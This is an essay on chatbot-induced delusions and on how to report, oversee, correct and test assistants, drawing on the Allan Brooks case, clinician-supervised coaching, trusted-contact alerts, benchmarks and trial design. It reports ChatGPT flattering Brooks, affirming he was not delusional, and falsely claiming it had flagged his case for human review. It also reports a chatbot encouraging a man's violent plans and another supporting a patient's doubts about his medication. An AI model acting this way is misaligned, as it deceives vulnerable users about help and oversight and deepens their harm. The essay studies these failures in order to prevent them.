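Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. Within days he believed he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments. The whole exchange took 300 hours over about three weeks, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

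Other people had chances to intervene. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. His brother told him to snap out of it, so Brooks began playing things down to him, and ChatGPT explained at length why Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur. When Brooks wrote, "I need human help," ChatGPT answered with compliments.

A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally changed the user's mind about his theory. Gemini had earlier told him that the theory would make him a modern Einstein if it worked. When he described it neutrally, as a hypothetical case, Gemini estimated that the chance of it being real was close to zero.

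Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses what followed. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, read the full transcript with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT claimed that it was escalating the conversation, that Brooks's distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. Hours later it told him that the case was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident". None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether other software has flagged a conversation.

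The false claim was dangerous because a person who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. Support first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered, then told him that chatbots can make mistakes and that he could give bad answers a thumbs-down. In another reply, which Milton quotes, a support worker acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", but by then Brooks had already broken free of the delusion.

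Adler also ran a set of OpenAI's classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as telling Brooks how special he was. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had released the classifiers as open-source research tools, that Adler applied them afterwards, and that the company had not said whether it used them in its product. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI had live warnings about Brooks and ignored them.

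The percentages also need to be compared with those from ordinary conversations. If the same classifiers found unwavering agreement in half of all conversations about recipes and cover letters, they would be a poor way to find people like Brooks. Still, such a long run of agreement with someone who keeps asking whether he is delusional seems a good enough reason to run a second, more careful check.

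### What a working report route needs

The failures in Brooks's case suggest four requirements.

1. **The assistant tells the truth about reporting.** Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and testing whether it describes them honestly. A correct reply to Brooks would have been: "I can't send this to OpenAI. You can report it through this form."
2. **Someone suitable reads the report.** Adler accepts that many support staff are not equipped to deal with a user in crisis and that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. Staff therefore need a quick way to pass on any complaint that mentions psychological harm, which they can do without judging whether it is justified.
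3. **The reader can see the conversation.** With the user's permission, the form should attach the relevant messages, along with any notes from memory that influenced them. A distressed person should not have to compile the evidence, as Brooks did.
4. **The reader can change something for that user.** They might delete stored notes that treat the belief as fact, move the user to a more careful model and send a plain correction of what the assistant got wrong. The user should hear what has changed and by when.

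Even a route that met all four would have come late for Brooks, because he complained only after he had stopped believing. A user who is still convinced is unlikely to complain or give a thumbs-down.

A developer could therefore also accept reports from relatives. Brooks's brother had recognised the problem while Brooks was still badly affected by it. But a relative may be mistaken, or may want to control the user, so a report should not give them access to the conversation or the settings. The developer could instead run a closer automated check of the assistant's replies, without telling the relative the result.

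### A therapist behind the assistant

A treating clinician already knows the user and has a reason to follow up. Grow Therapy, an American company whose network includes more than 25,000 clinicians, offers clients an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

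While one model writes the coach's reply, a second model checks the client's message for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms and violence at home. The response depends on how serious the signs are. If a client describes conflict with a partner, the coach may ask whether they feel safe at home. If a client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, shows the number for the American crisis line, 988, and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' coaching conversations and switch the coach off.

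Another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection. They start with safety events, and they read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, plus a random sample of the rest. Clinicians do not approve each reply. Scult and colleagues argue that requiring approval would be less safe than it sounds, because people struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour.

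Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the software flagged as low quality as in the others. The flags are useful for deciding what to read first, but this result doesn't show that the software finds most of the bad conversations. Suppose it flags 10% of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would find problems in 8% of those and 2% of the rest. The software would flag 8 bad conversations and miss 18. The random sample is essential because nobody would otherwise learn about the ones it missed.

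The reviews led to two changes relevant to correction. Clinicians noticed that the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the thresholds. They also found that the coach was increasingly siding with clients in their quarrels, partly because its context included so much of the earlier conversation. The company cut back that history. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked but give no figures.

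All five researchers have ties to the company: three are employees, one is an adviser and one collaborates with it on research. They report that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations. They don't report how many conversations the software paused, how many pauses were unnecessary or how quickly therapists responded. The response time would matter a great deal to the woman. If the software pauses her conversation at two in the morning and her therapist sees the alert at nine, she has a phone number to ring but no one else to talk to for seven hours.

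*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter research system, in which an animated character talks with therapy clients. If the software detects suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, it ends the conversation, shows crisis resources and stays locked until a clinician reviews the case. If it detects an active delusion or mania, it gives a fixed message saying that talking to the AI may not be helpful right now. The user can then continue, but the software keeps checking.

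The lock ensures that a clinician reviews the case before the assistant replies again, but it could last all weekend. The softer rule for delusions avoids that delay, but a user who is being drawn further into a belief can ignore the message. The fixed wording might also feel like the abrupt refusal that Ni and Yang warn about. The checks run alongside the reply and take effect one turn later, so one unsafe answer could reach the user first.

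Kamber and colleagues did not evaluate these safety functions. They compared the wording of replies in therapy excerpts, and 11 mental health professionals rated GPT-5.2's replies above those of the original therapists, 5.30 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale. These ratings are not evidence that the lock closes at the right time or that anyone comes to open it.

### Alerts to a trusted contact or a parent

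Most people who confide in a general assistant have no therapist connected to it. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to roll out the trusted-contact feature it had announced for adults, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user chooses one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in-app notification.

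The notice gives only the general reason, without a transcript, and encourages the contact to check in. The company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says that staff review the conversation for this purpose only after the user has seen the warning, and that the feature is not an emergency service.

This design avoids some obvious mistakes by letting the user choose the contact in advance, telling her about a possible alert before it happens and giving her a chance to call the contact herself. However, the feature wouldn't help the woman who is afraid of her colleagues unless she also mentioned suicide or self-harm, and it isn't available in shared workplace accounts. If she did trigger an alert, her sister would learn that suicide had come up but nothing about the car, the phone or the lack of sleep. She could fill that gap by telling her sister in advance what her bad nights are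 like.

The trained reviewers make it easier to justify notifying a relative. In the earlier example, a notice had to have at least a 9% chance of being needed, but after a weak classifier's flag the chance was only about 1%. Suppose reviewers pass on 80% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones. That multiplies the odds by 16 (0.80/0.05) and raises the probability from about 1% to 15%. Most notices would still be unnecessary, but on these invented numbers they would do more good than harm. Before review, a flag for explicit talk of suicide should be much more likely to be correct than one based on a score for delusional language.

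The need for human review also limits how widely such a feature can be used. By the earlier estimate, about 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each case took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need around 2,800 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of those users had named a contact, it would need around 28, not counting the work of reviewing false flags. OpenAI's small team may therefore cope while few people use the feature but struggle if it becomes popular.

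Parents can receive alerts about signs of acute distress in a teenager, not just talk of self-harm. ChatGPT also shows local helplines, may suggest a break after long use, and refuses to give instructions for suicide. These features apply whether or not the user has named anyone.

### What the other person does next

An alert helps only if the person who receives it responds well. University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* quotes a clinician who advises relatives to ask questions, listen without judging and keep the conversation open, while being firm about safety. Someone with early psychosis may already feel that their family is against them, and Brooks's response to his brother shows how easily a blunt remark can end the conversation.

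The clinician also suggests comparing answers from several chatbots. This helped Brooks, but only when he worded his question neutrally. A relative could therefore offer to help word it.

People who have been through something similar may be easier to believe. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised himself in it. His friends had known he was excited about an AI project, but not how deeply involved he was. He and Brooks now moderate a peer support group, which Milton reports had more than 200 members by January 2026. We can't tell from a few encouraging stories how often peer support works, and people it didn't help are less likely to become moderators.

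Help from other people can also fail if the assistant stays the same. Milton describes Joe Alary, whose therapist called the police because he sounded manic. He spent time on a psychiatric ward and was prescribed mood stabilisers, but his chatbot supported his doubts about the medication, and he didn't take it. His doctors had no way to correct the chatbot. A clinician who knows a patient uses a chatbot could ask to see recent conversations, then help the patient delete harmful notes and write an advance instruction.

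### When someone calls the police

Emergency services are the right choice when someone may be about to die or hurt another person, but calling them carries its own risks. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. He came to believe he had made contact with a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies seemed to encourage him, and only later did it urge him to get help. The same day, after an altercation, his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

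The father's call was understandable, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. But the case counts against treating a call to the police as the safe default for every serious flag. An automatic call would also leave out much of what a relative can tell the dispatcher, such as whether there is a weapon in the house, what calms the person down and whether a mental health team could come instead. If a woman believes she is under surveillance, police arriving because of something she typed would seem to confirm it.

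When the danger is immediate, the assistant can urge the user to call for help or to hand the phone to someone nearby, and it can help them explain what is wrong. It must also be clear about what it cannot do. Adler mentions a user, apparently Taylor, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

### People who leave or have no one to call

Involving other people can reduce the user's privacy. Grow's therapists can read what their clients tell the coach, so they learn much more than they would from a one-line notice. But a client who is ashamed of a thought, or angry with the therapist, may keep that from the coach or tell an unsupervised chatbot instead. Scult and colleagues believe that clients generally see the value of a supervised tool, but they give no figures on how many switch to an unsupervised one.

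Users hated it when OpenAI began passing sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to *AI craziness mitigation efforts*. Messaging a relative against the user's wishes would probably cause more resentment than an unwanted change of model. If frightened users respond by moving to a more permissive chatbot, a strict alert policy could make the average user of one product safer while putting those who leave in more danger. The developer would not see this in its own data, which would no longer include them.

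Other users have no professional or friend they can turn to. Kamber and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people in the median country, and waiting times in Europe that often exceed two months. Suggesting a trusted contact doesn't help a user who trusts nobody, and lonely people may be among those who rely on chatbots most.

The assistant should therefore check what help is available before referring someone. If the woman's doctor can't see her for six weeks, it could help her prepare a short account of her sleep and fears for an earlier appointment, look for a walk-in service, and ask who could keep her company. If there is no one, continuing to talk carefully is probably better than locking her out.

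### Public reports and legal duties

Brooks's complaint reached only the company it was about. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Drug safety offers a model for reporting problems to someone other than the company. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to a regulator without proving that the drug caused it, and investigators look for patterns across many reports.

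A reporting scheme for chatbots would need the product, the date, the model if known, a description of what happened to the person and, with their consent, the conversation. The date matters because a developer can replace a model overnight. The reports could reveal that a model had started to endorse delusions after a particular update, but not how common the problem was. People report more after a news story, many cases never reach anyone who would report them, and the regulator would not know how many similar conversations had ended well.

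Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, call for clinical surveillance in which patients can donate transcripts and researchers can link them to health outcomes. This would produce better evidence than unsolicited reports, but only about people who are in contact with a clinic and willing to share their conversations. Neither surveillance nor unsolicited reports would correct the assistant for the person reporting, unless the developer also received the case and had to respond.

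The law requires much less than this. Dohnány and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules for medical software because companies do not market them as medical products. Scult and colleagues note that Illinois, Nevada and Utah have restricted or banned chatbots in mental health care. These laws presumably affect a service like Grow's more than a general assistant that someone happens to confide in.

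California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, though that count can't show whether users reached anyone. The law as signed does not require operators to contact a relative or to report delusions.

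In the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November 2025, Brooks asks the court to go further by requiring ChatGPT to automatically notify a user's emergency contacts about suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs, and by having an independent monitor audit the company. The audit seems easier to defend than the automatic notices. Current detectors of delusion would raise so many false alarms that most of the notices would probably concern people who were not deluded, and some would go to a relative the user feared. A notice could have told James's friends how serious his situation was, but Brooks's brother already knew and needed a better way to help.

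## Testing whether a correction helps the person

An automatic notice to a relative might protect a user or drive them to another chatbot, and nobody will know which until someone follows up with the people affected. The same is true of the other corrections. Suppose a developer changes how the assistant answers the woman who fears her colleagues, and a month later she has stopped mentioning the car. Her chat log won't show whether she feels safer, has learned that the assistant won't discuss the car, or is discussing it with a different chatbot.

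A correction can make the assistant's reply safer, change what the user types, or improve how the user is doing. These are separate outcomes, and most tests measure only the first or second.

| Test | Are the replies safer? | Do the user's words change? | Does the user get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old conversations | Yes | No, because the user's messages are already written | No |
| Simulated users | Yes | Only the simulated user's words | No |
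| Live comparison of two versions of an assistant | Yes | Yes, while the user keeps typing | No |
| Trial with follow-up outside the chat | Yes, if the researchers can read the logs | Yes, if the researchers can read the logs | Yes |

The experiments with SIM-VAIL and DelusionScore used simulated users, so they can't show that anyone felt better.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* improves on simulation by using messages that real people wrote. The researchers cut the chat logs of 18 users into windows of up to 20 messages, chose windows that clearly showed a harmful or protective behaviour, and removed identifying details by hand. This left 677 windows (589 distinct), with 12,591 messages in total.

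At each of the user's messages, the model under test reads the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply from 0 to 10 for one of 16 behaviours, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. The researchers then discard the reply and continue from the original transcript. Even if a model answers the fourth message perfectly, the history it reads at the fifth still contains the original chatbot's endorsement. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model recovers from the original chatbot's mistakes, but it can't show whether a better fourth reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

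The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of the behaviours.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 90.8 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
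| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

A single score is not enough to judge a model. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions less often than either Claude model and never facilitated self-harm, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm. A developer who looked only for harmful content would miss this and rate the model among the best.

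The percentages for discouraging self-harm are hard to interpret on their own. They seem to count every reply in a window, including replies to messages that don't mention suicide, so even a sensible counsellor might score well below 100. The data are also limited, with the percentages for discouraging self-harm coming from six people's conversations and the percentages for facilitating it from five. GPT-5.1's labels matched the majority of human reviewers on 79.8% of a checked set, so small differences between models mean little.

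The study compared models, lengths of history and levels of reasoning effort, but did not test a correction. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content was 2.6 percentage points lower with more reasoning, but the confidence interval ranged from a 5.5-point fall to a 0.4-point rise, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 32.3%, well below that of the later GPT-4o.

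A developer could use the same method to test a correction fairly cheaply, by replaying the windows with and without an added warning, or with and without stored notes, which *DelusionEval* leaves out. A single run cost between $34 and $228 in fees, depending on the model. But a good result would show only that the replies look safer.

### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user can answer the new reply, but it may not answer as a person would. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6-Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time after challenges and endorsements alike.

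When GPT-6-Luna simulated users, it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong. A simulated user with a delusion might likewise abandon the belief because of what the simulator knows, and researchers could wrongly credit the assistant with the improvement.

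Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better as simulators. Their gap between challenge and endorsement was close to the real one, though both pushed back far too often overall. Language models labelled all the messages, and few of the users can have been in a crisis. Researchers should therefore check each simulator against real conversations before relying on it.

Customers who leave are harder to simulate than customers who buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a purchase. Given the same conversations, a simulator imitated the eventual buyers well. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their sampled messages, but the simulator showed it in only 13.5% when imitating them. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest,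 it became less eager on average, but mostly when imitating customers who had actually gone on to buy.

Sales chats are very different from conversations with distressed users, but the same problem probably occurs in both. If one in five real users would close the window when an assistant expresses doubt, a simulator that always replies will continue conversations that those users would have ended. A simulated user also can't switch to another chatbot unless the researchers provide one and know how often real people would switch.

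Simulated patients also resemble each other too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, at total scores from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. Even healthy students told to fake symptoms after an injury gave more realistic patterns of answers than the models.

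Overcorrection is difficult to test when nearly every simulated patient has nearly every symptom. Some frightened people sleep well, and an assistant that keeps asking them about sleep will annoy them, but with these simulated patients the question always seems appropriate. When the researchers gave the models real patients' symptom profiles to put into words, this restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews, which seems a worthwhile improvement for anyone who needs simulated patients.

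People also hide their beliefs and symptoms. Allan Brooks played down his theory to his brother, and a patient who fears being hospitalized may well play down symptoms to a chatbot. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that developers usually model simulated patients as cooperative and truthful. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common faults of simulated patients. A monitor that does well with simulated patients who state their symptoms openly may miss someone who types, "I'm fine, just tired."

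Researchers could add concealment, boredom and a second chatbot to the simulation and run it for a simulated month, but the result would largely reflect how often they chose to make each occur. Simulation is still the right place to find dangerous replies before a real person sees them.

### Auditing an assistant with its user

An outside tester also can't see what the assistant has stored about the woman. The position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that fixed tests with simulated users can miss harms that develop with a person's history.

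*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested whether a language model rates the safety of replies differently when it has information about the user. The ratings differed significantly, most of all for highly vulnerable users, and the extra information exposed risks that were otherwise hidden. Adding realistic personal details to the user's question improved the replies slightly for these users but did not close the gap. "Take a few days off and switch your phone off" is harmless advice for most people, but it could be dangerous for someone whose sister rings every evening to check on her.

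On a good day, the woman could choose a few conversations for an audit and give researchers permission to see them and the stored notes used in them. The researchers would regenerate the replies in the same product with her memory switched on, switched off and corrected. She and a clinician would separately mark the replies that would have helped or hurt her, then discuss any disagreements. She might explain that a question the clinician liked sounded like an accusation, or that a supposed delusion about her manager turned out to be true.

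A user who still believes her colleagues are watching her may mark agreeable replies as helpful, so the researchers should ask her again later. Volunteers are probably better than average at looking back on a crisis. Their logs also contain private information about other people. This kind of audit can find problems that no one thought to test for, but it can't show how common they are or whether fixing them improves anyone's health.

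### What the companies measure

The published figures from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier mostly concern the assistants' replies. The main exception is OpenAI's weekly estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that number fell after an update, it could be because some users had recovered, changed how they write, or left.

The companies could learn more from data they already hold. They could track the users who showed such signs in one week and report how many still showed them a month later, how many no longer did, and how many had stopped using the product. A company would have to link sensitive inferences about the same person over time, so it should ask for consent and delete the links afterwards. It would still need to contact some of the people who left to find out how they were.

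### Trials with real people

The best evidence about how chatbots affect people over time comes from trials that randomly assign people to different versions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomised both the chatbot's form (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and the conversation topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

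In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, which is the most quoted result, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

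Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions of the assistant, from cold and formal to very companionable. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The companionable versions left people in a better mood after each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, and sadder when the conversations ended, by 6 points. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

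That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect in this population. Someone who measured only mood after each chat would have concluded that the companionable versions were good for people. The trial also provides tentative evidence about overcorrection. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

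*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest thing to a trial of a safeguard. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it than those with the neutral one did by theirs, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

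The 0.19-point difference is small, and the team had classed this outcome as exploratory, but it suggests that replies which avoid automatic agreement can benefit people in ways they don't notice during the chat. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so users may still leave a better assistant for one that flatters them.

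These three trials recruited from the general public. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned a safeguard to people who have delusions or are in a crisis. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) calls for experiments designed with people who have had these experiences.

### A trial of gentle corrections

Such a trial is feasible if it never gives anyone a bad assistant. Every participant would use an assistant that already declines to confirm unsupported fears and responds to danger in the usual way. The trial would test whether it helps to add a gentle correction, such as "What else could it have been?" or "Could your sister come over tonight?" It couldn't measure how much harm sycophancy does, because no one would use a sycophantic assistant, but that limitation is acceptable.

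Participants would join while well and name an emergency contact. The researchers would assign half of them to the careful assistant alone. For the other half, whenever the software detected the person returning to a fear, it would randomly add or withhold the correction, with equal probability, at most once a day. Trials that randomise the same person many times are called micro-randomised trials.

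The next morning, a short message outside the chat would ask how distressed the person felt, how they had slept and how sure they were about last night's worry. For distress, the trial would estimate

β = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | the person was eligible at that moment],

where Y(1) is the next morning's distress if the assistant added the correction and Y(0) is the distress if it didn't. A negative β means that the correction helped. Researchers call the quantity that a trial sets out to estimate its estimand. This one is an average over eligible moments, so it gives more weight to people who have many of them. It also covers only the short term. To see what weeks of corrections do, clinicians who didn't know who was in which half would interview everyone after three months. The researchers would have to chase people who stopped answering, because they may be the ones doing worst.

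The team needs to measure overcorrection separately. The morning message could ask, "Did the assistant treat a real problem as a symptom?" The team would also count how many people stopped using the assistant within a day of a correction. Reviewers who hadn't seen the assistant's reply could judge whether the person had needed a correction. The team would then estimate the benefits and harms of correcting separately for moments when a correction was needed and moments when it wasn't. These estimates would replace the invented ones in the earlier test for acting on a weak signal.

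The randomisation should stop for one person as soon as they mention suicidal intent, ask to leave, go into hospital or worry their clinician. An independent board should be able to stop the whole trial on fairly weak evidence of harm. If ten serious events occurred, such as suicide attempts or emergency admissions, chance alone would put nine or more of them in the half receiving corrections only about 1% of the time. A board that checks every week will see false alarms more often than that, but stopping a harmless trial is a less serious mistake than continuing a harmful one.

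The researchers have to tell participants that software will monitor their chats and vary the replies. Knowing this could worsen the woman's fear, as any monitoring could. If it does, she should leave the trial and keep using the careful assistant.

### How many people a trial would need

Testing a correction on ordinary users would take an enormous trial because the outcome is so rare. To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

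n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If a correction halved the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, from 0.07% to 0.035%, n would be about 67,000. The whole comparison would depend on roughly 47 affected people in one group and 24 in the other.

Even that number assumes perfect detection. With the hypothetical detector from the first section, false flags would shrink the measured difference and raise the number required to about 233,000.

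| People and outcome | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users, signs in one week, perfect detection | 0.07% to 0.035% | 67,000 |
| All users, signs in one week, imperfect detection | 0.07% to 0.035% | 233,000 |
| Users flagged once by a weak classifier, then interviewed | 1.1% to 0.55% | 4,200 |
| People at high risk, worsening during the trial | 10% to 5% | 430 |
| People at high risk, distress score | 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |

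A large AI company could enrol 67,000 users in an afternoon, but it couldn't interview them all, and it would need their consent for an experiment on their mental health. Outside researchers will need an enriched sample, one with a higher share of people at risk.

Recruiting only from psychosis clinics would miss many of the people concerned. Among the 185 self-selected reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 5.9% involved someone with previous psychosis and 44.9% a suspected first episode. Most of the Vanderbilt patients were also in their first episode. A correction that helps someone who knows the signs of a relapse may not help someone who has never been ill before. The trial should therefore also recruit through early-intervention services, support groups and, with consent, the assistant itself, and report results for each group separately.

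A trial needs still fewer people if it measures milder outcomes such as distress, sleep or conviction, because everyone has a score. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations on social satisfaction. If 390 people each had ten eligible moments, a trial could detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations in next-morning distress from the coin tosses alone, provided the answers were roughly independent.

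A milder outcome can improve while the serious one doesn't. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, mood improved but emotional health didn't. Less distress can also be a bad sign, since a person who has become certain of a delusion may feel calmer than one who is still in doubt. The three-month interviews should therefore cover beliefs, daily life and time with other people as well as distress. A trial of 780 people would be too small to show whether corrections prevent suicides or hospital admissions. To find that out, researchers would have to combine several trials or follow very large numbers of consenting users through their health records.
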